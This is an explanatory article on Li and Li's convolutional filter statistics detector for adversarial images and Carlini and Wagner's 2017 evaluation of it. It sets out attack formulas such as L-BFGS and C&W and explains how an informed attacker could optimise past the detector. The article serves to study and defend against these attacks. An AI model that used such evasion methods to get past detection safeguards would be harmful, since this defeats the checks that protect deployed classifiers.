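# Li and Li's convolutional filter statistics detector for adversarial examples

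## Adversarial examples and the pattern Li and Li noticed in 2016

Li and Li's convolutional filter statistics detector is a method for detecting images altered to fool a neural network. Xin Li and Fuxin Li of Oregon State University proposed it in December 2016, based on a pattern they saw deep inside one network. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) explain that simple statistics of the network's inner layers feed a chain of classifiers that flags altered images, and a small blur then restores many of them. In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested both ideas among ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and reported that all ten fail.

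### Images that fool a classifier

An image classifier maps the pixels of an image $x$ to a label $C(x)$ from a fixed list. Carlini and Wagner call an image natural if it was created benignly. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ that is close to a natural image $x$ but receives a different label, $C(x') \neq C(x)$. The example is targeted if the attacker chose its label in advance. "Close" usually means a small Euclidean distance between the two images' pixel values, so that the images look alike to a person.

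The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered a series of quite different photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%; adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks the group had trained from scratch with other settings or on other data.

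Researchers call the recipe the L-BFGS attack, after the numerical optimization routine inside it. The attacker takes an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values, chooses a wrong label $l$, and looks for the smallest change $r$ that produces it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its valid range. A label jumps from one value to another and gives the optimizer no slope to follow, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

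$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The loss is small when the network gives label $l$ a high probability. A large $c$ keeps the change to the image tiny but may not flip the label, while a small $c$ flips the label but changes the image more. The attacker tries different values of $c$ and keeps the closest image that still gets the label $l$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) measures the change by squared Euclidean distance and Li and Li by the sum of absolute changes, but both versions produce the same kind of image. Fuxin Li's slides, *Characterizing adversarial examples in deep networks with convolutional filter statistics*, show a giant panda that a network recognizes with 99.32% confidence. Adding one faint pattern makes the network label it a goldfish (95.15%), and adding another makes the network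 label it a shark (93.89%).

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, also fooled a network, but they evolved their images artificially instead of starting from a photograph. For every label, their program stores the image that has so far drawn the highest confidence from the network. It picks one of these images at random, mutates it, and replaces the stored image for any label on which the mutant scores higher. In one version, each pixel mutates independently, and the results look like television static. In the other, mutations act on a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position, which produces symmetric and repeating patterns.

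Evolved images that looked like static mostly failed to fool AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection. Its median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although confidence passed 99% for 45 categories. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and a person who did not know the label would not guess it. Evolved images are not strictly adversarial examples, because no natural image lies close to them, but Li and Li used them to test whether their detector would catch a kind of image it had not been trained on.

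### Why refuse to answer

The obvious remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using an attack that needs less computation. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the network's error. For handwritten digits, the training cut the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

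Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks are vulnerable because they behave nearly linearly. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who shifts each input by $\epsilon$, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. Each input changes by only $\epsilon$, but the change in the sum grows with $n$, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. The group also argued that networks behave this way because it makes them easy to train, which suggests why the weakness is hard to remove.

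Nguyen and colleagues also tried retraining with an extra category for fooling images. For digits, evolution still produced new images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. For ImageNet, one round lowered median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected that patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

Carlini and Wagner write that by 2017 most defenses that tried to label adversarial examples correctly had proved ineffective, so researchers had turned to detecting them instead. Li gives a more principled reason for detection in the slides. A learning system does well between its training examples and poorly outside the region they cover. Adding adversarial examples to the training set enlarges that region, but some inputs still fall outside it, so the process, in Li's words, "never ends". The conservative approach is to find the edge of the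 region and decline to answer beyond it.

Li and Li put this as a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an image is adversarial, $e$ the chance of error on it if it is natural, $e_q$ the expected error if it is adversarial, and $e_a$ the fixed cost of abstaining. The system should answer only if

$$(1-p)\,e + p\,e_q < e_a$$

If $e = 0.1$, $e_a = 0.3$ and $e_q = 0.999$ (the error of blind guessing among a thousand categories), the left side is about 0.19 at $p = 0.1$, so the system answers, and about 0.46 at $p = 0.4$, so it abstains. The detector must estimate $p$, which requires much less than finding the true label of every altered image. But adversarial examples must still differ detectably from normal images, preferably in a way that an attacker cannot avoid.

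Li and Li acknowledge two grants from the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work through an AI safety program. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced about $7 million for 37 research teams, with funds from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. According to the institute's *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*, Fuxin Li received $121,642 for a project on confidence estimates that could stop a robot from acting on erroneous predictions. In Marquart's (2017) interview, *Making Deep Learning More Robust*, Li gave the example of a robot that mistakes a wall for an object, goes to fetch it and hits the wall.

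### Layers, directions and error rates

Li and Li looked for the trace inside a network usually called VGG-16, after the Oxford research group of Simonyan and Zisserman, who described it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). The first 13 of its 16 layers are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters, here 3 by 3 pixels, over the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it, and the network sets negative results to zero. Each filter thus produces a map of where in the image it responds. The first layer has 64 filters, so it outputs 64 maps, or equivalently 64 numbers for each location. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that each output depends on all the values in the previous layer. The first two of these have 4,096 outputs each, and the final one gives a raw score for each of the 1,000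 categories.

Each image produces 4,096 numbers, too many to interpret by reading them. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces them with coordinates along new directions, sorted by how much the data vary along each. It subtracts the mean, computes the covariance matrix of the outputs and takes that matrix's eigenvectors, largest eigenvalue first. If two outputs almost always rise and fall together, the first direction follows their common level and the second follows the small gap between them. An image with an unusually wide gap stands out along the second direction even if each output looks ordinary by itself.

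Li and Li used linear support vector machines (SVMs) to decide from such measurements whether an input was adversarial. A linear SVM multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training picks the weights that leave the widest margin between the two classes.

A detector's accuracy depends on the chosen threshold, so a single accuracy figure is a poor summary of its performance. Suppose a detector gives four adversarial examples the scores 90, 80, 60 and 30, and four natural images the scores 70, 40, 20 and 10. With a threshold of 50, it flags three of the four adversarial examples, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the four natural images, a false positive rate of 25%. A threshold of 75 gives rates of 50% and 0%, and a threshold of 25 gives 100% and 50%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs of rates for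 all thresholds. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen natural image. That is true of 13 of the 16 pairs here, so the AUC is about 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, warn that the AUC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, a false positive rate of 25% would mean about 250 false alarms for each adversarial image.

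### The pattern at layer 14

Li and Li ran PCA on the outputs of layer 14, the first fully connected layer, taken before the network sets negative values to zero. They used all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and 4,000 adversarial examples, which they made by applying the L-BFGS attack to randomly chosen images from that set.

Li and Li could not tell adversarial examples from natural images along the two directions of greatest variation, except that the adversarial examples sat mostly near the center. Over the first 500 to 700 directions, the adversarial examples consistently had smaller extreme values and a smaller spread than the natural images. Along the last 1,000 to 1,500 directions, they had a wider spread. On directions 3,547 and 3,844, for example, the natural images roughly followed a Gaussian distribution, while some adversarial examples lay 5 or even 10 standard deviations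 from the mean. A Gaussian variable falls at least 5 standard deviations from its mean about once in 1.7 million draws.

Li and Li think the attack dampens the informative directions, along which natural images differ most. The raw scores are consistent with this. Natural images had on average about one category with a raw score above 20, while adversarial examples averaged 0.01, or one such category per hundred images. The network's raw scores for adversarial examples were therefore low, even though it labeled them with more than 90% confidence.

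The contradiction disappears once one looks at softmax, the formula that turns raw scores $f_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If one category scores 22 and the other 999 score 12, the winner gets 95.7%, and subtracting 10 from every score leaves that unchanged. If the winner instead falls by 10 and the others by 12, its probability rises to 99.4%. Li and Li found a similar pattern in the adversarial examples, where the winning score was low and the rest had fallen further. The L-BFGS objective does not reward a high raw score as such, so low scores could be specific to this attack rather than a property of adversarial examples in general.

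Spread was also hard to use in practice, because it is a property of a group and a detector has to judge one image at a time. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) ran into the same problem in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, where their statistical test could recognize a batch of 50 adversarial inputs but could not identify individual ones. The last PCA directions seemed to avoid this problem, because an image 10 standard deviations from the mean stands out on its own, so Li and Li tried to build a classifier on those directions.

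Li and Li dropped this classifier because the last PCA directions contribute almost nothing to the network's own decision. An attacker who knows of the classifier can therefore remove the traces there and keep the wrong label. In the L-BFGS problem, the attacker would add one penalty term on the size of the projections onto those directions.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from a similar signal a few months earlier. In raw pixels, they found that adversarial images put abnormal weight on the low-variance PCA directions, and they detected these images with AUCs between 92% and 100%. When they added a penalty to their attack to force the weight back into the normal range, it produced no adversarial digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images, which are small color photographs. Carlini and Wagner later traced the effect on digits to border pixels that are nearly always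 zero in natural images. With their own stronger attack, they found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10.

Li and Li, by contrast, did not use the signal in the last PCA directions because an attacker could optimize it away, so they clearly had an informed attacker in mind. They instead computed statistics within each image at the convolutional layers and fed them to a cascade of classifiers. An attacker can compute these statistics too, so the same objection applies to them.

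## How the detector works and what its authors reported, 2016 to 2017

At layer 14, the unusual spread of adversarial examples was visible only across thousands of images. Li and Li avoided this problem by treating a single image as a large sample. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so one image yields thousands of sets of responses, which have their own average, spread and extremes.

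### From one image to a few hundred numbers

A convolutional layer with $K$ filters produces $K$ responses at each of its $n$ output positions. Li and Li treat the $K$ responses at each position as one draw from a $K$-dimensional distribution, so an image supplies $n$ draws. If an attack weakens the strong responses, statistics over all $n$ draws can reveal the change even when no single position looks unusual.

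The first statistic uses PCA, and the preparation for it involves only natural images:

1. Run the natural training images through the network and collect the layer's responses at every position.
2. Compute the average response $e$ and the principal directions $w_1, \dots, w_K$.
3. Project the responses onto each direction and record their standard deviation $s_k$.

For a new image with responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the detector subtracts the average, projects onto each direction, divides by the standard deviation and averages the absolute values over all positions:

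$$x_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\frac{w_k^\top (z_j - e)}{s_k}\right|$$

Taking the absolute value keeps positive and negative coefficients from canceling. Coefficients of −2, −1, 1 and 2 average to zero, and so do −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but the average absolute value is 1.5 for the first set and 0.15 for the second. Dividing by $s_k$ puts all directions on the same scale, so a direction along which natural images hardly vary counts as much as the first direction. If an image's coefficients followed a Gaussian distribution with the natural average and spread, $x_k$ would be about 0.80. With half the spread, it would be about 0.40.

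The other five statistics are simpler. They are the minimum, the maximum and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each filter's responses across the image.

Simonyan and Zisserman's VGG-16 pads the image borders so that filtering does not shrink the image. The first layer therefore outputs 50,176 values (224 × 224) for each of 64 filters, or about 3.2 million numbers. The detector reduces these to 384 by computing six statistics per filter. Li gives overfitting as the reason for not training on the filter responses directly. With only 2,000 adversarial examples, a classifier with three million inputs could memorize them.

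The detector loses all information about where in the image a response occurred, since shuffling the positions would leave all six statistics unchanged. Li and Li also expected these statistics to obstruct attacks that follow a classifier's gradient.

### The cascade

Each layer has its own linear SVM, and Li and Li chained the SVMs into a cascade, an idea they took from face detection. A face detector has to examine a huge number of regions in every photograph, and a quick first test can discard most of them. In Li and Li's detector, natural images are the easy cases that the early stages can clear. In early trials with VGG-16, Li and Li found that the first convolutional layer was enough to clear more than 80% of natural images without clearing any adversarial ones.

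An input that any stage judges natural leaves the cascade as natural. If a stage is unsure, the input moves on to the next layer's SVM, and the detector calls it adversarial only if every stage has flagged it. One "natural" verdict thus overrules all the earlier flags. (Carlini and Wagner later described this rule differently.)

Training starts with 2,000 adversarial examples and a pool of 45,000 natural images. The first stage trains an SVM to separate the adversarial examples from 2,000 natural images drawn at random from the pool. The procedure sets the SVM's threshold so that it flags 97% of adversarial examples on AlexNet and 98% on VGG-16. It then runs the SVM on the whole pool and removes every image the SVM classifies as natural. The second stage draws its natural images from those that remain, and later stages repeat the process, so they train on the natural images that look most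 like adversarial examples.

Each stage also adds its own statistics to those from earlier layers. If all nine stages on VGG-16 do this, the last SVM has 13,056 inputs, more than three times the number of images it trains on. Li and Li set the SVM's penalty for training errors very low ($C = 0.005$), which keeps the weights small and limits overfitting.

Because an adversarial example has to be flagged at every stage to be caught, the true positive rates $t_i$ of the $K$ stages multiply (here $K$ counts stages rather than filters). The false positive rates $f_i$ multiply too:

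$$T = \prod_{i=1}^{K} t_i \qquad F = \prod_{i=1}^{K} f_i$$

Some made-up cases show the effect. Five stages that each flag 97% of adversarial examples together catch $0.97^5$, or about 86%. Nine stages at 98% catch about 83%. Five stages that each wrongly flag 40% of natural images together flag only $0.4^5$, or about 1%. The cascade can thus tolerate many false alarms at each stage but very few misses.

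These examples treat the stages' rates as independent, which is unlikely because the stages share statistics. If the first stage flags an adversarial example, the second is probably more likely to flag it too, so the cascade could catch more than 86%. The natural images that the early stages flag are the hard ones, so a later stage that flags 40% of natural images in general will flag more than 40% of these. The formulas are exact only if each rate is measured on the images that reach that stage.

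### Detection results

Li and Li made 4,000 adversarial examples with the L-BFGS attack, trained the detector on half of them, and tested it on the other half together with 5,000 natural images. The training set did not include the originals of the test examples, so the detector could not benefit from training on the same photographs. For the evolved images of Nguyen and colleagues, the test set had 5,000 evolved and 5,000 natural images. They ran that test only on AlexNet, because the evolved images did not fool VGG-16.

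Li and Li also tried faster attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, but left them out of the main results. L-BFGS fooled the networks on every image with more than 90% confidence, which the faster attacks generally did not do. The main results therefore cover only L-BFGS attacks on photographs, and the detector was trained on the same attack.

Li and Li first tested each layer's statistics alone. They number the layers from 2 in their tables, apparently counting the input as the first, so the layers are renumbered in the table below.

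| Accuracy by convolutional layer (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, L-BFGS | 57.5 | 67.3 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 78.95 | | | | |
| VGG-16, L-BFGS | 72.1 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 81.4 | 74.3 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| AlexNet, evolved images | 93.45 | 98.3 | 97.9 | | | | | | |

Accuracy rises steadily with depth on AlexNet but peaks at the second layer on VGG-16. The 72.1% for VGG-16's first layer is hard to reconcile with the early trials, because a classifier that accepted 80% of natural images and rejected every adversarial one would be at least 80% accurate on any mix of the two. Perhaps the early trials used different data or a different threshold.

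The cascade did better than any single layer on the L-BFGS examples. Over 20 random trials, it averaged 83.4% accuracy on AlexNet, with an AUC of 90.7%. On VGG-16, it averaged 90.7% accuracy, with an AUC of 93.5% according to the slides. Li and Li think VGG-16's additional layers help by placing more constraints on the statistics.

For comparison, Li and Li ran OpenMax on AlexNet. Bendale and Boult (2015) designed OpenMax in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* as a replacement for softmax that can classify an input as "unknown". It uses the network's raw scores for all categories. For each category, it averages the scores of correctly classified training images and models how far the most distant of those images lie from the average. A new image labeled "hammerhead shark" should have scores close to the hammerhead average, including fairly high scores for other sharks. If its scores are too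 far from that average, OpenMax shifts probability to "unknown".

The cascade beat OpenMax by more than 9 percentage points in AUC and by 11 in accuracy. The comparison favors the cascade because it was trained on 2,000 examples of the attack used in the test, while OpenMax models only correctly classified images. Bendale and Boult had also left adversarial images out of their experiments. They expected OpenMax to reject an image of a hammerhead altered to pass for a scuba diver but to miss one altered to pass for a great white shark, so any result would depend on which pairs of categories the tester picked.

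The cascade reached 97.3% accuracy and an AUC of 98.2% on evolved images, without having trained on any. It could also exceed 96% accuracy with no false positives, which on an evenly split test set means catching more than 92% of the evolved images. Li and Li take this as evidence that the detector has learned what natural images look like in general, rather than features specific to one attack.

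Evolved images are an easy test, though. A single layer's statistics separated them from photographs with up to 98.3% accuracy, slightly higher than the full cascade's. Li and Li found that in AlexNet's first layer, the PCA statistics of evolved images differed greatly from those of natural images, while those of L-BFGS examples differed much less. A second attack that modifies photographs would have been a harder test of whether the detector generalizes.

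In the published version of their paper, Li and Li refer readers to supplementary material for additional results with the DeepFool attack and on ResNet, a deeper network. The attack, described in *DeepFool* (2015), approximates the classifier by a linear one, takes the smallest step that would change the linear classifier's label, and repeats this until the original classifier's label changes.

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. On 5,000 natural images and 2,000 adversarial ones, 90.7% accuracy means about 650 errors. The detector could make that many errors by wrongly flagging 13% of the natural images while catching every adversarial one, or by missing about a third of the adversarial images while flagging no natural ones.

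The mix of natural and adversarial images also affects what the accuracies mean. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Li give the same accuracies but describe a test set of 2,000 images of each kind. A detector that called every image natural would score 50% on that mix and 71% on the published one. The 57.5% for AlexNet's first layer would be below the 71% baseline.

Li and Li conclude that the cascade detects more than 85% of adversarial examples, close to the 86% expected from five stages at 97% each. If that was the rate on AlexNet, an accuracy of 83.4% implies that the cascade wrongly flagged 18% to 19% of natural images, whichever mix of images they used. Marquart reports better rates, with 90% of adversarial examples detected and a false positive rate below 10%, but does not say which network or attack they apply to.

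### Refusing to answer, or blurring the image

A system can decline to label a flagged image. Li and Li's framework only requires the system to compare the expected loss from answering with the fixed penalty for abstaining, whereas some earlier work on abstaining required it never to make a mistake.

Whether the system should abstain on a flagged image also depends on how common adversarial examples are. With the values used earlier ($e = 0.1$, $e_a = 0.3$, $e_q = 0.999$), it should abstain once the probability $p$ that the image is adversarial exceeds about 0.22. Suppose the detector catches 90% of adversarial examples and wrongly flags 10% of natural images. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, a flagged image has less than a 1% chance of being adversarial, so the system should still answer. Abstaining on every flagged image is better than answering only if more than about 3% of all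 images are adversarial.

Li and Li also tried to recover the correct label of a detected adversarial image by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it and running the network again. They expected this to work because Goodfellow and colleagues' analysis suggested that attacks exploit vulnerable gradients from the first convolutional layer onward, and Li and Li's own statistics suggested that L-BFGS weakens the filter responses there. Averaging should cancel the positive and negative changes and restore the original responses. For example, if an attack raised and lowered neighboring pixels in a checkerboard pattern, a 3 × 3 average would shrink the change to a ninth, while a large evenly colored area would stay the same.

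The measure was top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

| Images | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Originals, before the attack | 86.5% |
| Adversarial, no filter | almost 0% |
| Adversarial, 3 × 3 average | 73.0% |
| Adversarial, 5 × 5 average | 68.0% |
| Adversarial, foveation | 82.6% |

The larger filter did worse, presumably because it removes more of the detail the network uses. The 73.0% applies only to adversarial examples that the detector has caught. If it catches 83% of them, as nine stages at 98% each would, the two steps together recover the right label for about 61%, and that label may rank as low as fifth among the network's predictions. Natural images flagged by mistake would also go through the filter, and the table doesn't show how much accuracy the network loses on them.

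The foveation figure comes from Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. They cropped the image around the object and enlarged the crop to the network's input size. They argue that networks learn to recognize objects at different positions and scales, but that adversarial changes lose much of their effect when moved or resized. The 82.6% matches their result for VGG on their own adversarial images, using crops based on hand-drawn boxes around the object, so it isn't directly comparable with the blur result. With three crops chosen by software, accuracy was still 81.6%.

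Luo and colleagues also computed the attack directly on the cropped image, which reduced VGG's accuracy to 3.1%. Shifting the crop raised accuracy to 81.5%, because the attack's changes were specific to the first crop. Li and Li's blur had a similar advantage, since the L-BFGS attack had optimized its changes for the unblurred image.

Blurring had worked before on at least one adversarial image. Bendale and Boult mention a picture of a hammerhead shark that an attack had caused to be misclassified as a "scuba diver". After a Gaussian blur, OpenMax classified it as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79.

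Li and Li called their experiment "overly simplistic" and said its main purpose was to show how easily some adversarial changes cancel out. They concluded that networks of the time relied too much on tiny groups of neighboring pixels, which a person would ignore, and suggested building networks that take in larger areas at once.

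## Carlini and Wagner's test of the detector and the blur, 2017

The attacker in Li and Li's tests did not try to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner examined how well detectors work against a stronger attack and against an attacker who knows about the detector. They tested ten methods from seven recent papers, including Li and Li's cascade and blur.

Carlini and Wagner used two collections of small images. MNIST has 70,000 grayscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as trucks and airplanes. Their networks classified 99.4% of the digits and 91.5% of the photographs correctly.

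### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner distinguish attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier and is unaware that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and all its parameters, and tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the design and the training method but has neither the parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on other data, attacks the substitute, and hopes that the resulting images also fool the real detector. (The May 2017 preprint calls the three attackers oblivious, white-box and black-box.)

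Carlini and Wagner tried the zero-knowledge attack first, because any useful detector should catch it. They reason that a detector that fails this test will also fail the others, since an attacker who knows more can ignore the extra knowledge and run the same attack.

Carlini and Wagner also set a demanding standard for their own attacks. They assumed that a defender would accept a false positive rate as high as 50%, and aimed to push the true positive rate down to 50%, so that the detector would do no better than random guessing. They note that a real defender would probably need a false positive rate well below 1%.

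### The C&W attack

For the attack itself, Carlini and Wagner used the method they had introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$\min_w \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x') \qquad \text{where} \quad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$$

The attacker adjusts $w$ rather than the pixels. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every pixel of $x'$ stays between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $w$. Ordinary gradient descent is therefore enough, without the separate constraint that the L-BFGS attack needed.

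The first term is the squared Euclidean distance from the original image. The second is a penalty that falls as the network comes closer to giving the label $t$ that the attacker wants:

$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for category $i$, before softmax. If the target scores 5 and the highest-scoring other category scores 9, the penalty is 4. The penalty becomes negative when the target scores higher than every other category, but it never drops below $-\kappa$. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, a larger lead doesn't reduce the penalty further, so the optimizer can only improve the result by shrinking the change to the image.

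The setting $\kappa$ therefore controls confidence. With $\kappa = 0$, the target class scores only slightly higher than the next class, and Carlini and Wagner call the result a low-confidence adversarial example. Raising $\kappa$ produces high-confidence examples. Under softmax, a logit lead of 5 makes the target about 148 times ($e^5$) as probable as the next class.

The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attacker finds a good value by binary search. It multiplies the penalty, so a larger $c$ makes the label more likely to flip. In the L-BFGS attack, $c$ multiplies the size of the change instead.

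The changes can be tiny. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.169 across 3,072 pixel values, or about 0.003 per value, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. On MNIST it was 2.05, or about 0.07 per pixel. The network classified Li and Li's L-BFGS images with more than 90% confidence. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips may change the layers' statistics less.

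### The cascade results

Carlini and Wagner trained and tested the detector on adversarial examples from their own C&W attack. The first stage flagged 62% of adversarial examples and 37% of natural images on MNIST, and 56% and 40% on CIFAR-10. For the whole cascade, they reported false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, and concluded that the detector is not effective against their attack.

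The first stage was weak. On an evenly split test set, the rates above correspond to accuracies of 62.5% and 58%. Li and Li's own first stages had not been strong either, with reported accuracies of 57.5% for the first layer of AlexNet and 72.1% for that of VGG-16.

The first stage alone is not quite broken under Carlini and Wagner's coin-tossing standard. A defender who accepts a 50% false positive rate on MNIST could flag about a fifth of the cleared images at random, raising the true positive rate to about 70%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The same method gives about 63% on CIFAR-10. The first stage therefore gives some information about which images are adversarial, but far too little for a defender who needs a false positive rate below 1%.

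### The tests they did not run

All these results come from a zero-knowledge attack. Carlini and Wagner report no adaptive attack on the cascade because they think a detector that fails the easiest test will fail the harder ones. They conclude that none of the ten methods withstands an attacker with full knowledge, but for the cascade this is an inference.

It also means that they did not test Li and Li's claim that the detector's statistics would obstruct gradient-based attacks. In principle the claim looks doubtful. The maximum of a set of responses is one of those responses, so an optimizer can follow its slope by changing that response, and much the same holds for the minimum and the percentiles. In their conference talk, Carlini and Wagner give a general method for such attacks, minimizing $d(x,x') + L(x') + M(x')$, where $d$ is the size of the change, $L$ falls when the classifier errs,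 and $M$ falls when the detector accepts the image. Against Li and Li's cascade, $M$ would need to cover only one stage, because the cascade accepts an image if any stage classifies it as natural.

Carlini and Wagner also did not run the detector on ImageNet, the only dataset on which Li and Li had tested it. They argued that ImageNet is harder to defend. An attacker can change how a classifier labels an ImageNet image by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, while the changes must be about three times as large on CIFAR-10 and about ten times as large on MNIST. From experience with other defenses, they expected an attack on an ImageNet classifier to be even easier.

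But a detector can be hard to fool even if the classifier is easy to fool, and this detector should benefit from large images. It computes statistics over positions, and VGG-16's first layer has 50,176 of them for an ImageNet photograph. A CIFAR-10 image has at most 1,024 and an MNIST digit at most 784. If positions were independent, the random error in an average would be seven times as large on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and eight times as large on MNIST. Neighboring positions are similar, so these factors are only a rough guide.

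The supplement to Li and Li's published paper has some evidence on this point. They trained the cascade on DeepFool examples, with the 50-layer network ResNet-50 as the classifier, and tested it on 2,000 natural ImageNet photographs and 2,000 altered ones. The AUC stayed above 90%, and three layers were enough to find nearly all the adversarial images. DeepFool makes small changes because it stops soon after the label changes, so the result suggests that even small changes to large photographs can leave a trace that the detector picks up. Neither Li and Li nor Carlini and Wagner tried the C&W attack against the detector on ImageNet.

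### Two opposite rules for the cascade

The 92% and 98% figures have a more serious problem. Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that accepts an input only if every stage accepts it, but Li and Li's cascade accepts an input if any one stage does.

The confusion may have started with Li and Li's early trials, in which the first layer cleared more than 80% of natural images and no adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner restate this as an 80% true positive rate at a 0% false positive rate. If "positive" means adversarial, that describes a stage that catches 80% of adversarial examples and never flags a natural image, so it would make sense to reject an input as soon as the stage flags it. For the stage that Li and Li described, the "natural" verdicts are always right, so it makes sense to accept an input as soon as the stage clears it.

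Carlini and Wagner thank Fuxin Li for discussing the defense with them, but the description did not change. Carlini's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), gives the same rule.

The choice of rule makes an enormous difference. Suppose that a cascade has $K$ independent stages and that each flags a share $f$ of natural images. The false positive rate is then

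$$F_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-f)^K \qquad \text{or} \qquad F_{\text{all}} = f^K$$

depending on whether any one flag is enough or all stages must agree. The same formulas give the true positive rate if $f$ is the share of adversarial examples that each stage flags. The table applies them to five stages that all perform like the first one in Carlini and Wagner's test.

| | Natural images flagged | Adversarial examples flagged |
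|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one flag is enough | 90% | 99% |
| MNIST, all stages must flag | 0.7% | 9% |
| MNIST, reported | 92% | 8% (preprint only) |
| CIFAR-10, one flag is enough | 92% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, all stages must flag | 1% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, reported | 98% | 1% (preprint only) |

The reported false positive rates are close to those expected under the one-flag rule. Under Li and Li's rule, the same stages would raise almost no false alarms but would miss more than 90% of the adversarial examples.

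In the preprint, Carlini and Wagner added that the cascade detected only 8% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-10, which they called "worse than random guessing". These figures seem to come from the other rule. If the first stage keeps the same threshold inside the cascade, neither rule can produce both columns, even if the stages are not independent. If one flag is enough, the MNIST cascade must catch at least the 62% of adversarial examples that its first stage flags, not just 8%. If all stages must flag, it can flag at most 37% of natural images, not 92%.

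A detector with the preprint's CIFAR-10 figures would be very useful, because a defender could reverse its answers and catch 99% of adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 2% of natural images.

One possible explanation is that the figures count only the images that every stage got right. At the CIFAR-10 rates, eight independent stages would all accept a natural image 1.7% of the time and all flag an adversarial one 1% of the time, which fits the reported 98% and 1%. The same calculation with five or six stages comes close to the MNIST figures.

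Carlini and Wagner dropped the 8% and 1% from the final version of November 2017 but kept the 92% and 98%, and Carlini did the same in his dissertation. The web page *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes* links to the study's code, released under the BSD license. Apart from the published figures, the code is the only evidence of which rule the experiment used.

If the experiment followed the rule in the text, the 92% and 98% figures describe a different cascade from Li and Li's. The first stage's rates do not depend on how the stages are combined, so they count against the detector either way.

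Li and Li would have set the first stage's threshold much lower, so that it flagged 97% or 98% of adversarial examples instead of 62%. If the SVM's scores for the two classes follow Gaussian curves of equal width, a stage that flags 97% of adversarial examples also flags about 89% of natural images on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. Five independent stages of this quality, combined by Li and Li's rule, would catch 86% of adversarial examples but would also flag 57% of natural images on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10.

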